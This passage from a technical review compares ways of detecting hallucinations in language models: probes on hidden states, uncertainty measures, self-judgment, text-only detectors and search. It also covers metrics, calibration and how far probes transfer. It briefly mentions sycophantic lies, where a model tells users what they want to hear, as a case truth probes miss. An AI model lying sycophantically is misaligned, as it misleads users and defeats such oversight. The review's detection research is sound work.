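The same probe has an AUC of 0.85 on entity tokens alone. This lower figure measures what a user needs, which is the probe's ability to tell true names from false ones. The low base rates calculated above suggest that Liang and Wang's tests included many background tokens. Entity scoring also takes the highest score in each span, so a long invented citation counts once instead of 20 times.

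Scoring all tokens instead of only entities has an even larger effect on perplexity, which measures how improbable a token was under the model. When Obeso and colleagues scored entities written by Llama 3.1 8B, perplexity detected hallucinations with an AUC of 0.76 on LongFact and 0.90 on TriviaQA. Liang and Wang scored all tokens and report 0.46 and 0.30, which is worse than guessing. Perplexity probably does worse on all tokens because the later tokens of an invented name are easy to predict from the first, while ordinary words at the start of a clause can be hard to predict.

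### Both probes on the same hidden states

Lee and colleagues trained an MLP with 256 units on the same layer as their regularised linear probe. In all nine combinations of model and dataset, the two AUCs differed by at most 0.002.

Another of their comparisons may explain why MLPs sometimes appear to outperform linear probes. On instruction-tuned models, a linear probe with a weak L2 penalty had an average AUC of 0.935, and an MLP reached 0.950. With a penalty a thousand times stronger, the linear probe reached 0.957. A researcher who compared the MLP only with the weakly penalized linear probe would have credited the nonlinear layers with a gain that came from better tuning.

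Aiersilan found much the same with an MLP that had two hidden layers, of 256 and 64 units. Across three models and four datasets, its AUC was never more than 0.01 from the linear probe's. For Llama 3.1 8B, a network of this size has about 1.1 million parameters, roughly 260 times as many as a linear probe, so it overfits more easily. *Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?* (2026) compared the two kinds of probe on answers in English, Hindi and Hinglish, a mix of the two. MLPs rarely improved much on linear probes, and in several conditions with little data they did far worse.

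These results do not directly refute Liang and Wang, because both Lee and colleagues and Aiersilan gave each answer a single score and used answers from datasets instead of from the model being probed. Lee and colleagues suggest that this difference explains the disagreement. Single tokens in free-flowing text may need a more flexible probe, but showing this would require comparing well-tuned versions of both probes with the same loss and correct metrics.

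A token-level MLP can also do badly. Stack-Sánchez, Alvarez-Carmona and López-Monroy (2025), in *NLP_CIMAT at SemEval-2025 Task 3*, trained one on hidden states from Llama 3.1 8B for a competition on marking hallucinated text in several languages. Their score was the amount of text marked by both the probe and the human annotators, divided by the amount marked by either. For an MLP reading the model's last layer, adding a third hidden layer raised the score across all languages only from 0.190 to 0.201. In each of the 11 languages with reported results, marking the entire answer scored higher than their best MLP. In English, marking everything scored 0.349, while the MLP scored 0.174.

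### Probes that read many hidden states

A probe can also read many hidden states instead of processing one more thoroughly. Salehmohamed and colleagues compared five designs that read hidden states from all 32 layers of Llama 2 7B, for up to 96 tokens of each answer. Two were MLPs that read averages of these states, and the other three used attention, as language models do. Each probe gave one score to a whole answer. The table shows the results on 5,000 held-out answers.

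| Probe | AUC | Time for a single answer | Time per answer in batches |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP on the average of all layers and tokens | 0.744 | 1.66 ms | 0.15 ms |
| MLP on each layer's average | 0.807 | 1.55 ms | 0.19 ms |
| Transformer over all layers and tokens at once | 0.849 | 6.66 ms | 5.62 ms |
| Transformer within each layer, then across layers | 0.858 | 4.02 ms | 2.59 ms |
| Attention across layers, then a transformer over tokens | 0.829 | 4.68 ms | 1.34 ms |

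Even the slowest of these probes added less than 0.2% to the 4.3 seconds Llama 2 7B took to write an answer. Storage during training is a bigger burden, because the hidden states take up about 25 megabytes per answer, or about 260 gigabytes for the 10,500 training answers.

The gain from 0.744 to 0.858 is large, but it does not show that hallucination detection needs a transformer. The weakest design averages early layers with late ones and names with filler words, which probably blurs much of the signal before it reaches the MLP. The simplest MLP also overfitted badly, with an AUC of 0.95 on the data used to develop the probes and 0.74 on the held-out answers. None of the five designs is a linear probe on one well-chosen layer, an obvious alternative that would need less compute.

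The gains were smaller when the starting point was a single layer. In *Detecting Hallucination in Large Language Models Through Deep Internal Representation Analysis*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2025) began with one layer's internal state at the end of the answer, then added selected numbers from other layers and from the point just before the answer began. An MLP scored the combination. AUC rose by 1.4 to 4.9 points across five models, to between 0.73 and 0.79.

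Most of these probes need the finished answer, so they cannot flag a hallucination partway through a sentence. An attention probe can work during generation if it reads only the tokens written so far, or only those of one completed entity, as in *Features as Rewards* by Prasad and colleagues at the company Goodfire.

### Reading tokens in order

Hallucinated tokens come in runs. In RAGTruth, Itkin found that the token after a hallucinated one was also hallucinated 90.2% of the time, compared with 0.6% after a correct one. The median run was five tokens long. A detector that scores each token separately makes no direct use of this pattern.

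Itkin ran a controlled experiment to measure how much the pattern helps. The detectors used 33 features of the text instead of the model's activations, including whether a word appears in the source document, whether the source supports the sentence, and how surprising a small language model finds the word. The MLP had 112,000 parameters and the two-way recurrent network, which carries information from token to token, had 121,000, so size alone cannot explain the difference in their results.

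| Detector | AUC |
|---|---|
| Linear classifier, one token at a time | 0.730 |
| MLP, one token at a time | 0.765 |
| Two-way recurrent network, tokens in random order | 0.791 |
| Recurrent network reading forwards | 0.802 |
| Recurrent network reading backwards | 0.817 |
| Recurrent network reading both ways | 0.840 |

Nonlinear steps added 3.5 points, access to the other tokens added another 2.6, and knowing their order added 4.9. A detector that runs during generation can use only the tokens produced so far, which gives it about half of the two-way network's advantage over the MLP.

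The benefit may be even smaller for a system that flags entities, because much of the recurrent network's advantage comes from recognising the rest of a false span once part of it looks suspicious, and one high-scoring token is already enough to flag an entity. Finding where a false span starts is harder. The linear classifier located 52% of the starts to within three tokens, with a precision of 10%, and the two-way network located 30%, with a precision of 17%. The runs of false tokens are also partly a product of labelling, since annotators mark whole phrases even if only one word is wrong.

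Hidden states already contain information from earlier tokens, so reading them in order might add less than it does for text features. Itkin tested this on hidden states from two of the models that wrote the RAGTruth answers. Replacing a linear probe with a recurrent network raised AUC from 0.543 to 0.637 for Llama 2 7B and from 0.574 to 0.631 for Mistral 7B, but the text features did much better, at 0.770 and 0.833. For Llama 2 7B, he also fed a learned mixture of all 32 layers to a deep MLP, which reached an AUC of only 0.518. These scores are far below those of Obeso and colleagues, perhaps because RAGTruth labels depend on a supplied document and because Itkin scored every token. For checking an answer against a document, comparing the two texts may work better than probing.

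### When the extra capacity is worth having

A hospital or law firm with a few hundred labelled answers should use a linear probe, because an MLP is likely to overfit. With several thousand, an MLP is also worth trying, since training one takes little compute. The comparison is fair only if both probes use the same layer, labels and loss, and the linear probe's L2 penalty has been tuned. The test set should also contain people, drugs and cases missing from the training data, so that a probe can't score well just by memorising facts.

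Detecting small differences between probes requires a large test set. With 1,000 false entities, a measured recall of 70% is uncertain by about plus or minus three points, so most of the gains Liang and Wang report could be due to chance in a test of that size. Each probe also needs its own threshold, chosen on separate data. Otherwise, an MLP may rank entities well and still miss most of the false ones.

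If a well-tuned linear probe misses too much, a LoRA probe is a better next step than an MLP. In the entity-level tests by Obeso and colleagues, the LoRA probe raised AUC more, even with the KL penalty, than an MLP did in any of the controlled comparisons on hidden states. If the builder must not alter the model and lacks the compute to run it twice, an MLP is worth trying because it takes little compute, particularly for detecting false relations between real things, where its theoretical advantage is strongest.

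A network that reads text in both directions suits checking finished work, such as a legal brief before filing. It can use the end of a sentence to judge the beginning, and a delay of a few milliseconds doesn't matter. For warnings during a medical consultation, the builder should compare how well a forward-only network and the linear probe detect whole hallucinated entities, since better token scores may not produce more correct warnings.

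## Measuring a probe and comparing it with other detectors

On long factual answers, the best probes catch about seven in ten false entities while wrongly flagging one in ten true ones. Detectors based on the model's uncertainty catch three or four in ten at the same false positive rate. The probes' lead is smaller on short answers, and part of it may come from how researchers label test data. Even a probe that scores well may not give useful warnings, because most of its flags can be wrong when errors are rare.

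### Tokens, entities and whole answers

Researchers score detectors on tokens, entities or whole answers, and the choice can make the same detector look strong or weak. Token scores make a detector look better because most tokens are easy to classify. Entity scores measure how well it classifies the items a reader has to check. Answer scores measure only whether it flags something in an answer that contains an error, so a detector gets full credit for flagging a correct date when the actual error is a name.

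If an answer has 60 entities, 6 of them false, a probe with a recall of 70% and a false positive rate of 10% will on average catch about 4 errors, miss 2 and raise 5 false alarms. It classifies 88% of the entities correctly. A program that never flags anything gets 90%, so it would rank above the probe on accuracy.

Accuracy is even more misleading when the target is rarer. Gupta and Buscaldi (2026), in *External Observers May See More Clearly*, trained detectors to find the first token of each false span. In one of their test sets, only 57 of 11,914 tokens began a false span, so a detector that flagged nothing would be 99.5% accurate.

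AUC can mislead too. In another of Gupta and Buscaldi's test sets, 2.4% of the tokens were starts, and an MLP found them with an AUC of 0.90. AUC compares one start with one other token at a time, so it doesn't reflect that there are 40 other tokens for every start. The area under the precision-recall curve takes this imbalance into account. It is roughly the average precision across all levels of recall, and random guessing scores the base rate, here 0.024. The MLP scored 0.33, far better than chance, but at the threshold they used, it found only 39% of the starts, and two thirds of its flags were wrong.

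### How the base rate changes precision

If a share π of entities is false, a detector with recall R and false positive rate F has a precision of

πR / (πR + (1 − π)F)

The ratio of correct flags to false alarms equals the ratio of false entities to true ones, multiplied by R/F. For the probe above, R/F is 7, so an answer with 6 false entities and 54 true ones gets 7 correct flags for every 9 false alarms (6/54 × 7 = 7/9). The table shows the averages for answers with 60 entities.

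| False entities | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 12.6 | 5.4 | 4.2 | 75% |
| 6 | 4.2 | 1.8 | 5.4 | 44% |
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 5.9 | 11% |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 6.0 | 0% |

If all 60 entities in an answer are correct and false alarms are independent, a 10% false positive rate gives a 1 − 0.9⁶⁰, or 99.8%, chance of at least one false alarm. Almost every long answer would carry a warning, whether or not it contained an error. Reducing that chance to 5% would require a false positive rate below 0.1%. In practice, false alarms probably cluster in certain answers, so somewhat more correct answers would have no warnings.

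Counting flags separates correct answers from incorrect ones a little better than checking whether an answer has any flags. An answer with six errors gets 9.6 flags on average, compared with 6 for a correct one. But about one correct answer in seven would still get nine or more flags by chance. A probe can therefore be useful for finding suspicious entities but unreliable for classifying whole answers.

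The base rate also changes with the prompt. Fujikawa and Sato generated answers to LongFact questions with two models trained to follow instructions. With the original prompts, 83.6% and 72.8% of the answers counted as hallucinated. When the prompt asked for a set length, the rates fell to 12.3% and 14.8%. For the first model, a detector that classifies whole answers with 70% recall and a 10% false positive rate would have had 97% precision before the change and 50% after it. A hospital that edits its prompt should measure precision again, even if the model and the detector stay the same.

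### Calibration

A probe is calibrated if its scores match how often the entities are false, so that about 80% of the entities it scores near 0.8 are false. This matters because a reader who sees "80%" next to a drug dose will assume that four in five such doses are wrong. AUC and R@0.1 do not measure calibration. They depend only on how the probe ranks entities, so halving every score would leave both unchanged.

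The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error. A researcher groups entities by score and finds the gap between each group's average score and its share of false entities. The error is the average gap, weighted by group size. For example, if 60 entities average a score of 0.1 and 15% are false, while 40 average 0.7 and 50% are false, the error is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.20 = 0.11.

The detector in *Grounding Probes* feeds a finished answer and its source document to a separate open model, then uses a linear probe on that model's hidden states to estimate the probability that the answer contains something unsupported. On the RAGTruth test set, where 34.9% of answers contained a hallucination, the calibration error was 0.07 to 0.09, depending on the open model, and reached 0.12 on individual tasks. Some of this error probably comes from training, which pushed the scores up by giving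 hallucinated and faithful answers equal total weight.

Calibration got worse as the base rate moved away from 34.9%. For answers from the two models that hallucinated about 10% of the time, F1 at a threshold of 0.5 was 0.40, compared with about 0.75 on the full set. Part of that drop is unavoidable because precision falls with the base rate.

If only the base rate has changed, a builder can correct the scores with a short calculation. A score of 0.7 means odds of 0.7/0.3, or 2.33. A fall in the base rate from 35% (odds of 0.54) to 10% (odds of 0.11) multiplies those odds by 0.21, giving 0.48, or a score of about 0.32. If the errors look different in the new setting, the builder needs a few hundred labelled answers from it. The builder can then keep the probe's weights and fit only a new scale and constant for the total that goes into the sigmoid.

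### Token probability and entropy

The cheapest rivals to a probe use the probabilities that the model computes anyway. Perplexity for a single token is 1 divided by the probability the model gave it, so a token with a probability of 20% has a perplexity of 5. Entropy measures how spread out the probabilities were over all the tokens *v* that could have come next:

H = −Σᵥ p(v) ln p(v)

Entropy is zero if the model puts all its probability on one token, and 0.69 if it splits the probability evenly between two. Neither measure needs training data.

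Both measures combine uncertainty about facts with uncertainty about wording. After "Marie Curie was a", a model may divide its probability between "physicist" and "chemist", both of which are correct. It can also give a high probability to a false date it has learned thoroughly.

*Learning Auxiliary Tasks Improves Reference-Free Hallucination Detection in Open-Domain Long-Form Generation* (2025) split Llama 3 8B's answers to 200 LongFact prompts into claims and found that neither probability nor entropy reliably predicted which claims were correct, even when calculated only from entity tokens. Obeso and colleagues found that both did clearly better than chance on LongFact with the closely related Llama 3.1 8B. They scored single entities instead of claims, which probably explains some of the difference, because a claim can contain several sources of uncertainty.

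### Semantic entropy

Semantic entropy tries to remove the doubt about wording. The system asks the model the same question several times and groups the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other. If p(c) is the share of answers in group *c*, the score is

H = −Σ_c p(c) ln p(c)

Suppose six of ten answers about Curie's birthplace name Warsaw in various phrasings, three name Kraków and one names Paris. The semantic entropy is 0.90. It would be 0 if all ten named the same city and 2.30 if each named a different one. A model that gives the same wrong city ten times also scores 0, so the method cannot detect errors the model makes consistently.

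This takes five to ten times as much computation as generating one answer, according to a figure cited in *Grounding Probes*. It also has to be adapted for long answers. Obeso and colleagues cut the text off just before each entity, sampled ten short continuations and used GPT-4.1 to identify which ones had the same meaning. An answer with 60 entities would need 600 continuations and up to 2,700 pairwise comparisons.

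The adaptation also brings back some of the original problem. After "Marie Curie moved to Paris in", one continuation might give the year and another might be "order to study at the Sorbonne". These differ in meaning, so they raise the score even though neither is wrong. This rarely happens in short trivia answers, because the question determines what kind of answer is possible.

### Asking a model to judge

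A user can also ask the model whether it has hallucinated, which requires no access to its internals. Obeso and colleagues quoted a sentence from the model's own answer and asked it to say yes or no. They used only sentences whose entities were all supported or all hallucinated, which makes the task easier. The AUC was 0.81 to 0.89 on trivia but only 0.58 to 0.68 on long answers, and training the models for this task barely helped. Llama 3.3 70B did substantially better than Llama 3.1 8B.

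*Grounding Probes* compares the two approaches more directly, with the same model reading the same document and answer. Probes on the hidden states of four open models had AUCs of 0.88 to 0.89. When the same models were asked whether any part of the answer was unsupported, their probability of answering "yes" had AUCs of 0.42 to 0.73. At a threshold of 0.5, the smallest model had an F1 of 0.24, apparently because it almost never answered yes.

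These results apply to fairly small models that answer immediately. Models that reason before answering can be much better judges, as the o4-mini results below show, but they are slower and cost more.

### Detectors that read only the text

A separate detector is a neural network trained to find errors. It can work from the finished text, without the hidden states of the model that wrote it. This suits customers of closed models, who can see only the text.

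For text with a source document, *Grounding Probes* compares several detectors on the same 2,700 RAGTruth answers. MiniCheck, which judges whether a document supports a statement, had an AUC of 0.66. LettuceDetect, which marks unsupported spans, had an AUC of 0.86 with 396 million parameters and took 81 milliseconds per answer. The probes took 60 to 198 milliseconds, nearly all of it spent running the separate open model. They ranked answers slightly better than LettuceDetect, but at a threshold of 0.5 LettuceDetect had the higher F1, at 0.79 against 0.76 for the best probe. Averaging the scores of LettuceDetect and the best probe raised the AUC to 0.92 and F1 to 0.82, so the two evidently miss different errors.

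The most detailed results for text without a source are for mathematics. Min and colleagues trained TokenHD detectors by adapting Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Each detector reads a problem and its solution and scores every token in the solution without writing any explanation. The table shows, in percentages, token-level F1 on four sets of maths problems, all at a threshold of 0.5. The last column shows the percentage of tokens in fully correct Math-500 solutions that the detector leaves unflagged.

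| Detector | Math-500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Olympiad | Correct solutions unflagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TokenHD 0.6B | 63.6 | 61.4 | 64.3 | 65.0 | 94.8 |
| TokenHD 1.7B | 64.4 | 59.6 | 67.0 | 65.6 | 98.1 |
| TokenHD 4B | 64.6 | 63.7 | 67.3 | 67.0 | 98.1 |
| TokenHD 8B | 64.6 | 63.6 | 68.9 | 68.5 | 98.7 |
| Qwen3-8B without training | 49.5 | 47.0 | 48.9 | 46.0 | 99.8 |
| QwQ-32B | 55.1 | 50.6 | 56.2 | 52.5 | 99.8 |
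| o4-mini | 71.4 | 67.7 | 76.1 | 70.3 | 99.9 |

Training clearly helps, since the smallest TokenHD detector has a higher F1 than QwQ-32B, a reasoning model about 50 times its size. But the F1 scores cover only solutions that contain an error, and a user doesn't know in advance which ones do.

The last column matters because flags in correct solutions lower a detector's overall precision. On Math-500, the 0.6B and 8B detectors have almost the same F1, but the 0.6B detector flags about four times as many tokens in correct solutions. Suppose every solution has 500 tokens, each wrong solution has 100 false tokens, and both detectors have 65% precision and recall on wrong solutions. If three in four solutions are right, overall precision is about 54% for the 8B detector and about 37% for the 0.6B detector.

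OpenAI's o4-mini beats every TokenHD detector on every measure in the table, although its lead may be inflated because two other OpenAI models, GPT-5 and o3, produced the reference labels. But Min and colleagues report a higher AUC for TokenHD 8B than for o4-mini on Math-500, 0.89 against 0.85. TokenHD gives every token a score, while o4-mini only marks spans as wrong, so all its unmarked tokens tie. AUC depends partly on how a detector ranks the tokens below the threshold. That ranking helps a user who wants to move the threshold, but not one who needs a single list of errors.

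### Long answers and trivia

Obeso and colleagues compared their probes with perplexity, entropy and semantic entropy on long answers to 1,000 LongFact prompts and on answers to trivia questions from TriviaQA. They scored every entity that Claude had labelled in the LongFact answers, but for TriviaQA they scored only the entity that answered the question. The table shows the AUC for two Llama models.

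| Detector | LongFact, 8B | LongFact, 70B | TriviaQA, 8B | TriviaQA, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| Entropy | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.94 | 0.84 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| Linear probe | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| LoRA probe | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.98 |

On LongFact, both probes do much better than the other methods, and semantic entropy does no better than perplexity and entropy, which take much less compute. For the 70B model, the LoRA probe beats the best non-probe method by 0.19 on LongFact and 0.14 on TriviaQA. For the 8B model, its lead is 0.13 on LongFact but only 0.03 on TriviaQA, where the linear probe does slightly worse than entropy, which needs no training. At a 10% false positive rate, entropy catches 86% of the 8B model's wrong TriviaQA answers, while the linear probe catches 76%.

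The next table applies the 70B results on LongFact to the answer with 60 entities and 6 errors. Each detector raises 5.4 false alarms on average.

| Detector | R@0.1 | Errors caught, of 6 | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.30 | 1.8 | 25% |
| Entropy | 0.30 | 1.8 | 25% |
| Semantic entropy | 0.39 | 2.3 | 30% |
| Linear probe | 0.65 | 3.9 | 42% |
| LoRA probe | 0.72 | 4.3 | 45% |

The LoRA probe catches almost twice as many errors as semantic entropy, which would help a reader decide what to check first. But despite its AUC of 0.90, it misses more than a quarter of the errors, and more than half of its flags are wrong.

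The probes' scores were similar for dates, people, organisations and other common entity types, so a builder doesn't need a separate probe for each. Three other models gave similar results with only 2,000 labelled answers each. Their linear probes had AUCs of 0.82 to 0.85 on LongFact. The signal also exists in much larger models. At the EMNLP conference, Han and colleagues (2025) presented factuality probes for models with up to 405 billion parameters. As Gupta and Buscaldi point out, these probes give each claim a single score, so their results are not comparable with scores for entities or tokens.

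Bhatnagar and colleagues also compared probes with semantic entropy on short answers to TriviaQA questions. The probes reached an AUC of 0.89 on Llama 2 7B, compared with 0.81 for semantic entropy. The scores were 0.94 and 0.78 on Qwen2.5-7B, and 0.89 and 0.76 on Gemma 3 4B. The probes were small networks with millions of parameters rather than linear probes, but they added less than 0.1% to the computation needed for generation.

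### Which comparisons are fair

The comparison on LongFact is fair in that every detector scored the same entities in the same answers, used the same rule for combining token scores where one was needed, and was measured at the same false positive rate. But Obeso and colleagues trained the probes on thousands of labelled answers to similar prompts, while the uncertainty methods had no training. A builder without labelled data cannot expect to match the probes' results.

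The labels are a more serious problem, because Claude labelled both the training answers and the test answers. Claude sometimes flags obscure but true facts as hallucinations, and a probe that has learned to do the same is scored as correct when it matches Claude's errors in the test. Uncertainty methods can't learn this error because they aren't trained on the labels.

The audit with planted errors suggested that, if 20% of entities are false, only 56% of those Claude labels "hallucinated" are actually false. A perfect detector of falsehoods would rank the other 44% no higher than other true entities, so its AUC against Claude's labels would be about 0.78. Even if 40% of entities were false, its AUC would be about 0.89. The LoRA probe for Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.90, higher than both figures, so either Claude's labels are more accurate on natural text than on planted errors, or the probe has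 learned some of Claude's mistakes, or both. Only a test set labelled by people could show how much each contributes.

The probes' lead cannot come entirely from imitating Claude, because the TriviaQA labels come from known answers and the probes for the 70B model are well ahead there too. But the TriviaQA test leaves out questions that the model answers inconsistently, which probably raises every detector's score. It also has equal numbers of right and wrong answers, which makes precision look far better than it would in most real use.

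Tuning on the test data can also inflate a score. Bhatnagar and colleagues reported each probe's score at its best layer for each dataset, whereas semantic entropy has no layer to choose. The probes' leads over semantic entropy of 8 to 15 points on TriviaQA are too large for this to explain, since a poor choice of layer usually lowers the score by only a few points. *Grounding Probes* is unusually open about the problem. Its best result is the highest score among eight pairs of detectors, on test data that the researchers had already used to score about 944 configurations. They estimated the inflation by repeatedly choosing settings on half of the data and testing on the other half, and found that it was only 0.002 in AUC and 0.007 in F1.

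A comparison should also include a trivial detector. On the question-answering part of RAGTruth, ranking answers by length alone gives an AUC of 0.71, higher than MiniCheck's result on the full test set. A detector that scores 0.75 on the question-answering part may have learned little more than that long answers contain more mistakes.

No one has yet fairly compared TokenHD with a probe on factual text. TokenHD's scores are for maths solutions and are calculated over tokens, while Obeso and colleagues calculate theirs over entities.

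### When search is the better choice

Search-based checkers such as SAFE and FActScore may need dozens of searches for one sentence. That is too slow to warn the reader mid-sentence, and the cost would be noticeable for a clinic that handled thousands of answers a day.

But search can find facts that the model never learned. It also gives the reader a source to check, which a lawyer or doctor needs before relying on the statement. Search is therefore better when the text is finished and an authoritative record exists, as with the citations in a brief or the doses in a discharge letter. A probe is more useful while the text is still being written, or when there is too much text to check in full.

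In specialised work, many factual errors remain even with web search, and about three in ten of Claude Opus 4.5's claims failed in Fan and colleagues' tests with it. Min and colleagues are therefore too optimistic about such work when they argue that search largely solves the problem. That belief is one reason they concentrate on mathematics. Checking claims by search also introduces mistakes. If Obeso and colleagues' labelling system performed as well as it did on planted errors, it would catch about 5 of the 6 errors in the answer with 60 entities and raise 8 or 9 false alarms, for a precision of 36%.

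That figure is lower than the LoRA probe's 45%, but it doesn't show the probe is more precise. The probe's test used the search system's labels as the correct answers, so the search system would have scored 100% on it. A fair comparison would need entities that experts had checked by hand. A search-based checker's false alarms are also easier to resolve than a probe's, because a doctor can open the page the checker relied on and see the mistake.

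Privacy can rule out web search. Gupta and Buscaldi give this as a reason to use internal signals in models that run locally and offline. A hospital in that position could still check doses against its own copy of a drug formulary and use a probe for statements the formulary doesn't cover.

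## Testing a probe on new subjects, models and kinds of error

A probe that does well on familiar data may have learned how falsehoods appear in the model's hidden states, or only something that tends to accompany falsehoods in one dataset, such as long answers or a certain type of task. Tests on unfamiliar data help to show which, but their results conflict. Some probes trained to find false names and dates also detect wrong solutions to maths problems, while others do no better than guessing on a new dataset. Narrow training data and flawed benchmarks explain much of the disagreement. But probes often miss errors that the model recalls as readily as facts, and this looks like a real weakness.

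### Long answers and short ones

Obeso and colleagues trained some linear probes for Llama 3.1 8B only on long answers to LongFact prompts and others only on short answers to trivia questions, then tested each probe on both types of answer. On trivia, the probes trained on long answers came within 0.05 AUC of those trained on trivia. On long answers, the probes trained on trivia scored about 0.10 AUC lower than those trained on long answers, and training on more trivia did not close the gap.

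Long answers are harder for a probe than trivia answers. A trivia answer has one entity that matters, and the question determines its type. In a long answer, the probe has to score dozens of entities of different types, surrounded by text that may already contain mistakes.

A loss of 0.10 is large in practice. It would lower the linear probe's score on LongFact from 0.85 to 0.75, about the same as perplexity, which needs no training. Trivia is easy to label, but it can't replace labelled long answers.

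### Text from other models

Obeso and colleagues also trained a LoRA probe for each of five models and had each probe score the other four models' answers. AUC was typically only 0.02 to 0.04 lower than when the probe scored its own model's answers.

To score text written by another model, a probe uses the hidden states its own model produces when processing that text. The probe therefore cannot rely only on internal signs of uncertainty in the model that wrote the text. It must also detect conflicts between the text and information stored in its own model, or signs of error in the text itself.

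Probes on larger models detected hallucinations better in every model's text, and every probe did worse on text from larger models. Obeso and colleagues suggest that small models cannot recognise some of the facts in larger models' text. The larger models' adapters also had more trainable weights, which may partly explain why their probes did better.

Labeled answers from one model can also be used to train a probe for another. A probe for Mistral Small 24B did about as well when trained on answers from Llama 3.1 8B as on Mistral's own, with scores differing by at most 0.02. A law firm that changes models can therefore reuse its expensive labels, though it has to train a new probe.

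*Grounding Probes* reports similar results for checking answers against a document. Leaving one model's answers out of the training data lowered AUC by at most about 0.02. But all six models that generated the answers date from 2023, and text from current models may well be harder to check.

A change in how the software loads the model can reduce a probe's performance more than a change of writer. During development, the same researchers accidentally ran a model at a different numerical precision from the one used to train the probe, and AUC fell by 0.02 to 0.16. A hospital that compresses its model to save memory should test the probe again.

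### From names and dates to mathematics

The most surprising favourable result comes from MATH, a set of competition problems. The probes had been trained on factual answers, not maths solutions. Obeso and colleagues had each model solve 500 of the problems and used a language model to judge the final answers. Solutions contain few names or dates to score, so the researchers gave each solution the score of its highest-scoring token.

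| Detector | AUC, 8B | AUC, 70B | R@0.1, 8B | R@0.1, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.714 | 0.780 | 0.16 | 0.43 |
| Entropy | 0.782 | 0.689 | 0.45 | 0.32 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.852 | 0.793 | 0.58 | 0.40 |
| Linear probe | 0.845 | 0.864 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| LoRA probe | 0.885 | 0.875 | 0.69 | 0.65 |

For the 70B model, both probes clearly outperform the uncertainty methods. For the 8B model, semantic entropy slightly outperforms the linear probe, although it needs ten extra solutions per problem. The LoRA probe usually outperforms the linear probe, but not in recall on the 70B model.

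Taking the highest score tends to give long solutions higher scores, as it does long entity spans. Hard problems tend to need longer solutions and to cause more mistakes, so length could explain part of the AUC. Length probably doesn't explain all of it, because entropy, scored in the same way, reached only 0.689 for the 70B model.

The probe could also be recognising hard problems instead of wrong solutions. Comparing right and wrong solutions to the same problem would show which it is recognising. The AUC also does not show whether the highest-scoring token is where the mistake is, and a user would need to know the mistake's location to correct it.

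*Knowing When to Quit* (2026) reports that probes transfer between sets of mathematics problems. An MLP probe trained on GSM8K, a set of school problems, did almost as well on the much harder OlympiadBench as a probe trained on OlympiadBench itself. Transfer in the other direction was slightly weaker, but the transferred probe beat every baseline in both cases.

### Where transfer fails

*Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, by Dubanowska and colleagues at Samsung, reports the most discouraging results. They trained linear probes on Llama 2 7B's answers in RAGTruth, where a hallucination is anything the supplied document does not support. Each probe used the last token to give the whole answer one score. AUC was 0.80 on RAGTruth but 0.51 on SQuAD, whose questions also come with a passage.

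Dubanowska and colleagues traced much of the 0.80 to RAGTruth's mix of tasks. Llama 2 7B hallucinated in 86% of its descriptions of businesses, 52% of its answers to questions and 46% of its summaries. Labeling every description hallucinated and every other response faithful gives an AUC of 0.71 without using the text of the responses. Azaria and Mitchell's method scored 0.70, and ReDeEP, a more elaborate detector that tracks how the model uses the document, scored at most 0.75. A probe can easily learn this rule, because the last token's hidden state is enough to tell perfectly whether the task was a description. Within a single task, the linear probes' AUC was only 0.64 to 0.69.

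SQuAD has only one task, so the rule is useless there. The drop to 0.51 shows that these probes learned little that carried over, but other probes might carry over better.

*Grounding Probes* supports this. Its probes were trained on 15,090 RAGTruth answers, about five times as many as any one model contributed to the dataset. Averaging the hidden states of all the tokens in an answer beat using the second-to-last token's hidden state by at least 0.10 AUC. The mix of tasks mattered less, since the best probe's AUC was 0.89 on the whole test set and 0.86 when averaged over the three tasks.

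Without further training, these probes scored 0.84 to 0.94 on questions from HaluEval, another dataset, but only 0.68 to 0.80 on its dialogues and 0.64 to 0.70 on its summaries. RAGTruth contains no dialogues, which may explain the lower scores on them. But it does contain summaries, so training on one kind of task does not guarantee that a probe will work well on the same kind of task in another dataset.

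A probe can also learn a direction that separates true from false in only one dataset. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) describes probes trained on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. On three other datasets, the probes' average AUC ranged from 0.39 to 0.66 across eight models. New probes trained on each of those datasets scored between 0.61 and 0.96, so the information was there, but in a different direction from the one the original probes had learned. CH-Wang and colleagues had left open whether more varied data would help probes transfer. It did for three of the models, where training on several datasets and testing on one left out raised AUC by 23 to 42 points.

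*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports a similar pattern in Llama 3.3 70B. Probes transferred well among five kinds of true and false statement but missed sycophantic lies, in which a model tells users what they want to hear. A probe trained on one unusual kind of deliberate lie had an AUC of about 0.28 on ordinary statements, meaning it usually scored false statements as more truthful than true ones. A probe trained on all the kinds together worked on all of them.

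The choice of layer also affects how well a probe transfers. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes trained on simple affirmative statements classified such statements almost perfectly from layer 4 onwards. On negated versions of the same statements, the probes in layers 4 to 10 had an AUC near 0, labelling true statements false and vice versa. The problem disappeared in the middle layers. Comparing layers only on familiar data would miss this difference, so the comparison should include unfamiliar data.

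Probes may generalize better on some models than on others. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) compares three models on three sets of questions. When tested on a new set, probes for Llama kept 81% of their lead over always guessing the more common label. Probes for Gemma and Qwen did worse than that guess on average, although Gemma's had done fairly well on familiar questions.

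### Benchmarks that give the answer away

Some high scores are weak evidence that a detector can find hallucinations, because the way the benchmark was built reveals the label. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) compared 22 detectors on six datasets. In four of the datasets, the prompt contains a correct answer and a false one that the model did not write, and the two often differ in style.

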